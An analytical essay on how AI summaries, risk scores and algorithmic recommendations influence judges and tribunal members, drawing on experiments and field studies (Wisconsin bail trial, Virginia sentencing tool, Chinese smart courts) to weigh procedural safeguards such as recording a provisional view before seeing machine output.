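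A tribunal that runs such a test has to be willing to act on the result. If its members miss most of the planted errors, it can give them more time per file, stop producing drafts for cases like the late appeal, or ask the legislature to authorise automated rulings openly. In the EU, the legislature would then have to write safeguards for the claimant. He doesn't get these while everyone assumes that the person who signed his refusal also made the decision.

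## Choosing what the adjudicator sees, and when

The Colombian judge's ruling on the autistic child's therapy survived because he had made up his mind before he consulted ChatGPT. A tribunal can build the same sequence into its software by hiding any recommendation until members have formed a view. Public agencies usually do the reverse. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes this process, in which the system gives its assessment first and the official then confirms or modifies it.

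An AI system's output can shape a ruling even when it doesn't recommend one. A summary selects facts, highlighting may direct attention, and a figure gives the adjudicator a starting point.

### Summaries and highlighting

Suppose the tribunal's system sums up the late appeal in three sentences about the 24 days, the hospital stay and the daughter's visits. All three are true and none is advice, but they leave out the phone call. The member could catch a false statement by checking it against the file, but to catch an omission she would have to read the whole file, the work she hoped to avoid.

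Highlighting looks safer because the full document stays on the screen, but a hurried reader might skip from one coloured patch to the next.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of help on 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read the same three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The highlighting was a by-product of the model that wrote the summaries, with darker shading for words that had influenced the summary more.

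Students without help took about 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took just under 16, or 30% less. The summary alone saved no time, and students given both seemed slower than those given only highlighting, though that difference was less certain. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

The students also said whether the plaintiff should win, and neither kind of help changed their answers. That is fairly reassuring, because the summaries presented the plaintiffs' allegations as facts. One began "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which the plaintiff still had to prove. In a parallel study with the same participants, highlighting didn't change the share of time that readers gave to each part of a document, which is evidence against the reasonable worry that it distorts attention.

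The conditions were kind to the AI, however. The researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had both judged the summary fit to publish, a standard that 58 out of 100 met, so nobody saw a bad one. The students also had questions that sent them back to the full text. A member with 40 files has no quiz to send her back to the hospital letter. And a one-sentence summary is so short that nobody could mistake it for the case, whereas a good two-page summary might well replace the file. (Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, employed two of the four researchers, under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.)

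Small differences in design can determine whether highlighting saves time. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the same highlighting cut the time two lawyers needed to review a summary from 148 seconds to 83. A second version, which marked the words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary, saved no time.

### How a first figure pulls

Anchoring is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a judge has read the file and is inclined to give 24 months. The screen then shows a recommendation of 36, and she gives 30. One can describe her sentence as a weighted average:

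sentence = (1 − w) × her own view + w × the figure shown

Here w, the weight of the figure, is (30 − 24) / (36 − 24), or 0.5. Suppose that someone had entered a previous conviction twice and the correct recommendation was 28 months. With the same weight, she would have given 26 months, so the 8-month error in the recommendation adds 4 months to the defendant's prison sentence.

The judge is unlikely to notice. She disagreed with the machine and chose 30 months, six months below its figure, so the decision may feel independent to her, and a count of overrides would include it.

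A judge has good reason to move towards a recommended figure if it reflects what other judges give in similar cases. The problem is that she gives a wrong figure as much weight as a right one.

With automation bias, by contrast, the person uses the machine's output as a shortcut and stops looking for other information, or stops thinking about the information she has. In the sentencing example, she would give 36 months. An anchored judge may read everything and still not move far enough from where she started. Warning judges that the system makes mistakes might therefore help with automation bias but do little about anchoring, since the judge who gave 30 months already thought the recommendation was wrong.

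Anchoring's effect on real sentences is hard to show. The US federal sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. An article quoted in a literature review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission says the change had little or no effect on the average length of federal sentences, and attributes the guidelines' influence mainly to anchoring. But the average could also have stayed about the same because judges agreed with the guidelines.

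Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, avoided this problem by studying errors in calculating the recommended sentence in Maryland, where the guidelines are advisory. About one in ten worksheets contained such an error. An error changes the recommendation but not the crime, the defendant's record or the judge's opinion of either. Sentences followed the mistaken figure, though not equally for every type of offence, so the figure itself must have had an effect.

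This is better evidence than a laboratory can provide, because the judges and the prison terms were real. But the errors weren't quite random, since complicated cases probably produce more of them. The lawyers may also have used the wrong figure in their negotiations, so some of the effect may not have come from the judge's own thinking. Finally, people calculated these figures by hand from official guidelines, and a figure from an AI system might have a stronger or weaker influence.

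### Judging before the machine or after it

Agudo and colleagues directly tested the effect of viewing order. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials there reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people from Spain, nearly all with no background in justice. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other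 group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating and confirming or modifying it.

In the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave the right answer, against 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the wrong rating too, and only 43.2% of them gave the right answer when they confirmed or modified their answer. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group gave the right answer, a difference small enough to be chance.

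Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right answer. Since the only options were high, medium and low, the other 67 must have chosen "medium", halfway between the witnesses and the machine. Some of them may have chosen it anyway, because two of the seven statements were a little ambiguous. Otherwise, this looks more like anchoring than automation bias, because they compromised between the two, as did the judge who gave 30 months.

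The second experiment left out the ambiguous statements and involved 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants rated guilt themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average of 18.1, and people who had already seen the AI's rating gave 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8 respectively.

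If the AI's "high" counts as 100 and its "low" as 0, the formula from the sentencing example gives the wrong rating a weight of about 0.12 in the first comparison and 0.11 in the second, much less than the invented weight of one half. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, likewise describes the effect of algorithmic recommendations in laboratory studies as modest. But the cases in the two comparisons had obvious answers, and participants had a chance to reject the rating before giving their judgement. The weight might be larger in a case that could go either way, such as the late appeal.

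Judging first again did not protect the final answer. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of the people who had judged first got all three difficult cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. Seeing correct ratings first had seemed to help people in the first experiment, where 63.2% of those who did so judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. That advantage disappeared in the second experiment.

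So a tribunal that asks its members for a provisional view could lose most of the benefit when it then shows them a draft. This may be partly due to the study's screen design, which required participants to confirm or modify the machine's assessment even when they had just given their own. A tribunal could instead treat the member's provisional view as the decision that stands, and ask her to identify something in the file that supports a change before she makes one. Agudo and colleagues did not test this.

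Under another proposed remedy, the human decides, the AI offers a second opinion to catch human errors, and another person or a committee settles any disagreement. This might be worth the expense for prison sentences, but hardly for every late appeal.

The participants weren't judges, which is an obvious gap in this evidence. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that laypeople and professionals behave alike with such systems, but a tribunal member has training, a hearing and a duty to give reasons. Recent studies of sitting judges mostly address other questions. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. *Judging AI* examines whether the way a message presents AI makes judges more open to it. No known 2026 experiment varies what sitting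 judges see in a case, or when they see it.

### When people can choose to ask

If seeing an output too early is the problem, a court could show it only to adjudicators who request it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people could consult an AI assistant or ignore it. They were studying cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement.

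The participants solved seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a ChatGPT window they could use as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

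People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65.3% without it, and it wasn't significantly lower among people whose assistant was wrong more often.

The average of 71.0 and 31.5 is about 51, so people were slightly more accurate even with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with no assistant. Its wrong answers were mistakes that many people would have made anyway, which helps explain the result. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and an overconfident adjudicator has less reason to go back to the file.

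The second experiment added time pressure. Some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. They chose to use it, so they may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result is relevant to any court with a long queue. Depending on its quality, a system could help hurried adjudicators a great deal or leave them much worse off than if they had guessed.

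In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right, which adjudicators seldom do. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the other group, but still followed most of them.

Across all the experiments, people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, which is probably too many. Some people may have already settled on the same wrong answer, and others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Accuracy also fell below that of people working alone, which is better evidence of the assistant's influence because access to it must have caused the extra mistakes.

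The puzzles also have a single right answer. A good-cause decision may not have one, so both a researcher and the tribunal member herself would find it harder to tell when she had followed bad advice.

### Three procedures for the late appeal

*Output first* makes most sense when the work consists of searching. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied such work in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A court may give a default judgment when the defendant never responds, but it still has to check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. Their assistant goes through the requirements and makes recommendations, citing the documents. Its users made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time than people working unaided. The gains were largest where a requirement called for an extensive search.

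In the late appeal, the member could use an output like this to quickly find the dates of the agency's letter and the hospital admission, and click through to check both. She could also follow a citation to the hospital letter, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give that letter.

*Own provisional view first* has the best experimental support for the part of the decision that requires weighing. Besides their own results, Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then made another were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the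 most carbohydrate in a meal. Wrong AI advice did less damage if they had answered once before seeing it, though it still did some.

Green and Chen's participants ended up more accurate, but Agudo's didn't. One possible reason is that Green and Chen's participants revised their own estimates, while Agudo's had to confirm or modify the machine's. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess, but it is another reason to leave the member's own view on the screen.

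The main drawback is the extra time, because the member has to read enough of the file to form a provisional view before she can write it down. None of these experiments shows how long that would take in a tribunal. If reading without a summary took an extra 20 minutes per file, a queue of 40 files would take over 13 hours longer, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

The other risk is that a member who has written "no good cause" may start to defend that first impression. The nearest evidence is a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also described by Agudo and colleagues. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. They changed their own prediction in only a minority of cases. That could be stubbornness, or a sensible response to a program that is wrong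 almost a third of the time. Many of Agudo's participants did the opposite and abandoned a right answer, so it is unclear whether adjudicators would cling to their first view or give it up too easily.

A tribunal can reduce the risk that a provisional view hardens by asking for it after the hearing. Judge Norton often changes her mind at a hearing, so she shouldn't be asked to commit herself before it. It may also help if members write down doubts instead of a verdict, because they then have less to defend. A member might write, for example, that the phone call sounds plausible but that it isn't clear what the daughter knew.

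*Output only on request* leaves the adjudicator in control and fits CEPEJ's advice that judges may choose not to receive suggestions. It also means that no output influences her in cases where she doesn't ask for one. In Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments, people who used the assistant at most once performed much like people without it.

But showing a recommendation only on request gives the least protection to those who need it most, because participants who trusted AI more were more likely to consult it and to follow it when it was wrong. Nor does it ensure that a member reads the file first, since a tired member can ask for a recommendation before she opens it. Shaw and Nave did not compare an optional assistant with one that answers automatically, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice itself helps. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that turning off thought can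 sometimes be a good thing, but that high-stakes decisions may need roadblocks that make people think. Requiring the member to record her own view before she can ask would be one such roadblock.

A tribunal could show the system's outputs at different stages. It could provide the timeline and any highlighting from the start, with links to the documents, because the system most clearly saves time in finding material. The member would then hold the hearing and write down her provisional view. She could ask for a recommendation, or for a list of points she had overlooked, only after that. A sentencing judge could likewise write down a provisional sentence before seeing the recommended one. If she wrote down 24 months, saw a recommendation of 36 and then wanted to give 30, she would at least know that she had moved by six months, and could ask herself what in the case justified the change.

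The timeline could still omit the phone call. A simple precaution is to go through it aloud at the hearing, with an interpreter if necessary, and ask the man what is missing.

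## Weighing a recommendation and departing from it

Whether a judge is right to move six months towards a recommended sentence depends on how good the recommendation was and how much of it she already knew. With risk scores, simple arithmetic shows how far she ought to move, and researchers have measured how far real judges do.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a bail judge reads a defendant's file and thinks there is a 30% chance he will reoffend before trial. She then checks a risk tool, which flags him. The tool flags 60% of the defendants who go on to reoffend and 30% of those who don't.

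Out of 100 defendants like him, 30 will reoffend, and the tool will flag 18 of them. It will also flag 21 of the 70 who won't. The chance that a flagged defendant reoffends is therefore

18 / (18 + 21) ≈ 46%

So the flag should raise her estimate from 30% to about 46%, which still makes him more likely than not to avoid reoffending. If the tool hadn't flagged him, her estimate should have fallen to about 20%, because 12 of the 61 unflagged defendants reoffend.

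This calculation assumes that the flag gives her new information. But many risk tools rely mainly on the defendant's age and criminal record, and the judge has just read about both. If she arrived at 30% partly because he is 19 and has four convictions, raising her estimate to 46% counts his age and record twice.

To avoid this, she would need to know how the tool performs among defendants whose risk she would put at 30% from their files alone. It will be worse at separating those who reoffend from those who don't in this group, because she has already used much of the same information. If it flags 50% of those who reoffend and 40% of those who don't, then out of 100 such defendants it flags 15 who reoffend and 28 who don't, so her estimate should rise only to 15/43, or about 35%. If the tool used only age and record, and she had already given both exactly the right weight, the flag shouldn't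 change her estimate.

The difference between 46% and 35% can decide whether the man goes home. If the judge thinks releasing someone who reoffends is one and a half times as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved, she should jail a defendant only if the risk is above 40%, where the two expected harms are equal (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1). Counting his age and record twice raises her estimate from 35% to 46%, which is enough to keep him in jail.

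The 40% threshold comes from a value judgement about the two kinds of mistake that data cannot settle. Albright's (2025) *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* therefore separates an algorithm's predictions from its recommendations, which add a choice about what to do at each level of risk. When a tool displays "detain", somebody has already chosen a threshold, so a judge could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

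In practice, no judge knows how a tool performs among defendants whose risk she would have put at 30%. She can instead start from how often people with the same score reoffend, and then adjust only for facts that the tool doesn't use, such as a new job or a threat to a witness. She could list those facts before she looks at the score, so that the score is less likely to anchor her. But she has to know what goes into the score, which the secrecy in *Loomis* made difficult.

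The tribunal member can make the same mistake without any numbers. If she has already considered the daughter's visits, the message on her screen about contact with a relative gives her no further reason to refuse the appeal. She also can't calculate how much weight the message deserves, because nothing that happens later will reveal whether the man had good cause, whereas a released defendant either reoffends or doesn't.

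### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a risk score by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1. The imaginary tool that flags 60% of people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't has an AUC of 0.65, if ties count as half.

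That is typical of real tools. In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The larger studies of sentencing tools found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75.

More sophisticated methods may not improve on this much. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a simple points-based tool that Virginia's courts used in sentencing non-violent offenders. In an *Online Appendix* (2023) to a later version, they reported an AUC of 0.579 for the tool and only 0.591 for a machine-learning model they built with more information about each offender. They suggest that such figures are low partly because the tool covers only people convicted of similar, fairly minor offences, who are hard to tell apart.

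A judge who wants to turn a score into a percentage needs the score to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend. A good AUC isn't enough, because it only measures how well the tool ranks people. According to *Man and machine*, very few validation studies report calibration. Virginia's worksheets gave judges a ranking without reoffending rates.

Most studies also count new arrests or convictions, because nobody can observe every crime. Two people who behave identically may therefore be counted differently if the police patrol only one of their neighbourhoods. Records of missed court dates are more reliable.

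Even a tool that makes errors at the same rate in two groups can mislead a judge about one of them. Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of another reoffend, and that the tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 30% of the rest in both. Of the flagged defendants, 46% reoffend in the first group and 33% in the second. A judge who treats every flag as a 46% risk will be too harsh on the second group. If the designers adjust the tool until flagged defendants reoffend at the same rate in both groups, its error rates will differ instead. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't meet both standards of fairness except in highly unusual circumstances.

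### The Wisconsin trial

The best evidence on how judges use risk scores comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge decides whether to release him on his signature or require cash bail. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court, commit any new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend signature release or cash bail. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases, while the researchers knew the recommendation in all of them.

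Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. From their counts one can work out how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation:

| The tool recommended | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Release on a signature | 85.1% | 88.6% |
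| Either | 69.9% | 75.5% |

*Man and machine* says judges followed the recommendations they saw 70% of the time, but in these counts 70% is the judge's blind agreement with the tool, meaning how often she reaches its answer without having seen it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, to 75.5%. Someone who knew only that last figure might think she relied heavily on the tool. The tribunal whose member signs 97 of every 100 drafts has no such comparison between seen and unseen recommendations.

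The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could see whether someone released on a signature missed court or committed a crime, but not whether someone who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Because the cases were divided at random, though, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved. If the judge released more of them on a signature in one half, she must have wrongly demanded cash from fewer people in that half. Measured this way, there was no significant change in how often she wrongly demanded cash or how often she released someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime.

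The tool would have done worse by itself. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, whereas the judge required it in about a quarter, whether or not she saw the recommendation. Following the tool every time would have meant requiring cash bail from many more people who would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in the judge's place, and it too was less accurate than the judge, although models have improved a great deal since 2024.

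An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the scores had little overall effect on decisions. It did find hints that they made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men whom the tool rated as risky, and such opposite changes can offset each other in the average.

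Both analyses use interim data from a single county. The judge who decided without the tool in one case had also seen it in others. If she learned what it tended to recommend and applied that in every case, the trial would understate the tool's influence. Still, the trial involved real court cases, and the judge clearly still made the decisions.

### Virginia's judges lose interest

Virginia introduced its tool for non-violent offenders statewide in 2002. The state had decided to keep violent offenders in prison longer, and it hoped to free up beds by diverting a quarter of non-violent offenders to probation or other lighter punishments. If an offender's score was low enough, the judge saw a tick on the cover sheet beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

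Judges followed that recommendation in 44% of cases. To find out whether the tick itself had any effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared very similar offenders on either side of the cutoff, where those who scored just below it got a tick and those just above did not. Those with a tick were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The tool influenced judges, but not as the state had intended. Judges seem to have become harsher towards offenders who didn't get a tick, and the overall imprisonment rate stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude in the published version that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety.

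Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison as an adult added only nine. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, and they were often lenient with offenders under 23 despite their high scores. If judges had followed the tool strictly, young offenders' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. It would be unfair to call these departures errors of prediction, because the judges may have known that young men reoffend more often and still thought them less to blame.

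Other departures are harder to defend. Among offenders with high scores, judges were more likely to be lenient to white offenders than to Black ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide. But in the courts that responded to it most, Black defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by about four percentage points relative to white defendants'.

The tool's influence also faded. The effect of the tick was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of offenders recommended for diversion by the tool who received it fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have decided that the scores weren't much use (one told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics"), or the novelty and the training may have worn off.

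### Which departures beat the algorithm

If judges often ignore a tool that predicts better than they do, this harms both defendants and the public. The best-known estimate of that harm comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). According to *Man and machine*, they trained a machine-learning algorithm on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. The algorithm could have cut crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

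The gains were possible because the judges in the data were inconsistent. They released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones.

These gains come from a simulation in which nobody could overrule the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such simulations exaggerate judges' mistakes, because a judge who is lenient with a teenager may have a purpose that the simulation doesn't measure. That objection is weaker here than in Virginia, because the law allowed these bail judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Kleinberg's algorithm was also more elaborate than most scores in use, and the much simpler tool in Wisconsin did worse than the judge.

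In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The overall rate was 18% because the algorithm recommended release in most cases.

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, and that doesn't make her a bad predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to infer how they would have behaved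 if released. Cases reached the judges almost at random, so the researchers could base this on the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by flipping a coin. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

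The stronger and weaker judges overrode equally often and used the facts in the score similarly. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing about another defendant committing a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

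This is the strongest evidence for making judges follow an algorithm, and it challenges the assumption that a human adds wisdom. But the judges were working in poor conditions. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant nothing, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study therefore covers departures based on written reports, and it doesn't show how well judges do when they depart from a recommendation because of something they learned by asking questions.

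Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify which ones did. A court that wanted to leave discretion only to the best 10% of its judges therefore wouldn't know whom to choose.

A judge who is thinking of departing from a recommendation should ask what her reason is. A fact that the tool lacks is a good reason only if it bears on the prediction, and an out-of-state address mostly doesn't. If she is relying on the same age and record that the tool has already counted, she should be slow to trust her own weighing of them over the tool's. If the law gives her another aim, such as leniency towards the young, she can depart even if she fully accepts the prediction.

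### Does this evidence rule out role reversal?

*Man and machine* concludes that the available evidence doesn't show judges relying too much on algorithms or using them as mental shortcuts. This is well supported for American judges and risk scores. In Wisconsin, judges disagreed with the tool in about a quarter of the cases in which they saw its advice, and in Virginia they rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion. Ji expected judges' reliance on software to grow with time, but in Virginia it shrank.

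But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States. Most of those tools add up points from a short checklist. A Virginia judge who ignored the tick did no extra work, because she had to choose the sentence either way, whereas a judge who ignores a finished draft has to write another one. The temptation Ji described comes mainly from software that saves work, and studies of risk scores can't show how judges respond to such software.

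Even a recommendation based on a simple score can have a large effect when it changes who takes the blame. Kentucky's bail judges already had risk scores when a new policy in June 2011 began recommending against money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The scoring method did not change, but decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in those groups. Some of that increase may have come from the policy's other requirement, that judges consider the scores. Albright estimates that judges were already doing so in about 80% of cases and, after allowing for this, attributes a 30–40% rise in decisions without money bail in borderline cases to the recommendations alone.

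Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, much as Belgium's early-release algorithms do. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have worked the same way. It could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend.

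Fear of blame can also push judges towards harshness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little.

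None of this proves that judges gave up their own judgement. Kentucky's judges may have already wanted to release more people and welcomed the excuse. Even so, the freedom of judges in Wisconsin and Virginia may have depended partly on how easy it was for them to disagree.

### China's smart courts

Departing from a recommendation seems to be much harder in some Chinese courts. Since the 2010s, China has been building "smart courts", which digitise and partly automate the handling of cases. The sources on them differ greatly in quality.

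The most sweeping claims come from officials. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reports on an article by the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre and his colleagues, who wrote that the system was connected to the desk of every working judge in the country. They said that it recommends laws, drafts documents and alters what it identifies as human errors in a verdict, and that AI had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. These figures come from the institution responsible for the system, which has an obvious interest in its success.

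Press reports in 2022 also described a rule requiring judges to explain in writing any rejection of the system's recommendation. If every court enforced such a rule, it would be a clear example of making departure harder. But a press report about a national rule is weak evidence of what happens in thousands of courtrooms, so scholarly findings matter.

Papagianneas (2021), in *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, analysed an official report from 2020 and found no standard smart court. Progress was uneven, partly because some provinces had more money than others. The court in Yibin, in Sichuan province, built a platform for supervising judges. The platform can freeze a case until the judge has met the supervision requirements and the court's president has approved. The assistant at the high court of Jiangxi province was meant to relieve overworked judges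 by organising files, finding similar cases and producing documents, but it also records every procedural decision, and managers can use the records. Papagianneas concludes that both systems strengthened supervision and left judges with less discretion, although only Yibin's was designed to supervise them.

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, by Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar at New York University, gives the clearest account of what judges face when they depart from a recommendation. Drawing on fieldwork and documents, Luo describes systems that warn when a judge's draft differs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines. Some systems also propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before she can go on. Judges must also search for similar cases before they rule, and the court's own administrators often define what counts as similar.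 Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called the platform for drafting judgments "multiple-choice justice".

Luo's findings support the press reports that judges may have to explain why they depart from a recommendation, but differ in that the explanation goes to the judge's superiors. This matters because an explanation to the parties helps them understand or appeal the ruling, whereas a judge who explains herself to the people who run her court may be thinking about her career.

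All this is hard to reconcile with the Supreme People's Court's official position that AI results are for reference only and that judges may decline AI help. Formally, both could be true, because a judge might be free to ignore a suggested ruling but still have to explain why her own differs from similar cases selected by the software. The Leiden University dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice?* argues that the goals of China's reforms look contradictory from outside its political and legal system but not from within it. It describes a widespread belief among China's elite that justice must be scientific to be fair. Someone who believes that may see an unusual ruling as a faulty measurement and find it natural to demand an explanation.

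It seems reasonably certain that some Chinese courts use software that detects departures, and that judges in at least some of those courts must justify departing. But Luo's short account doesn't show how many courts do this or how often judges depart anyway. Nobody appears to have published a Chinese equivalent of the Wisconsin trial, in which decisions were made both with and without the recommendation. The evidence doesn't justify concluding that Chinese judges in general have stopped using their own judgement, or that they disagree with their software as freely as judges in Virginia do.

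One should also remember the corruption that Ji acknowledged. A litigant whose opponent has bribed the judge might be very glad of an alert.

### Who should have to give reasons

A court that adopts a recommendation tool has to decide who must explain herself: the adjudicator who departs, the one who follows, or both.

There is a case for requiring an explanation only from adjudicators who depart from the recommendation. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did harm when they overrode the algorithm. A judge who had to write "lives in another state" as her reason for jailing someone might notice how weak it was. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a tool is unlikely to achieve reform unless judges face a "meaningful penalty" for deviating from it. Evidence from Virginia supports this, since judges there were free to ignore the tool and largely did.

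But having to explain each departure also gives members a reason to follow the recommendation, which CEPEJ's rule against making judges justify departures would remove. If an explanation takes ten minutes, a member who departs in 10 of her 40 files spends 100 minutes more than a colleague who accepts everything. The extra work discourages good departures as well as bad ones, to the detriment of claimants who need the member to notice something the system missed.

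Requiring an explanation only from adjudicators who follow the recommendation would reverse the incentive. They would have to show that they had looked at the case, which helps if the danger is that they will sign without thinking. But agreement is the usual result even when judges haven't seen the tool's advice, as the 70% in Wisconsin shows, so most of the explanations would be written for cases where nothing was wrong. A tired adjudicator could also avoid the requirement by making a small, pointless change.

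The best general rule is that adjudicators give ordinary reasons about the case, and none about the tool, whether they follow a recommendation or depart from it. A tribunal that combined *Loomis* with CEPEJ's advice would be applying this rule, and departing from a recommendation would require no more of its members than following it.

A system can also treat following and rejecting a recommendation equally by requiring an explanation for neither. Virginia required judges to explain a sentence in writing only when it fell outside the range in its guidelines. For low-scoring offenders, the tool widened that range to include the lighter punishment it recommended, so judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why. But an offender sent to prison despite that recommendation never learned the reason.

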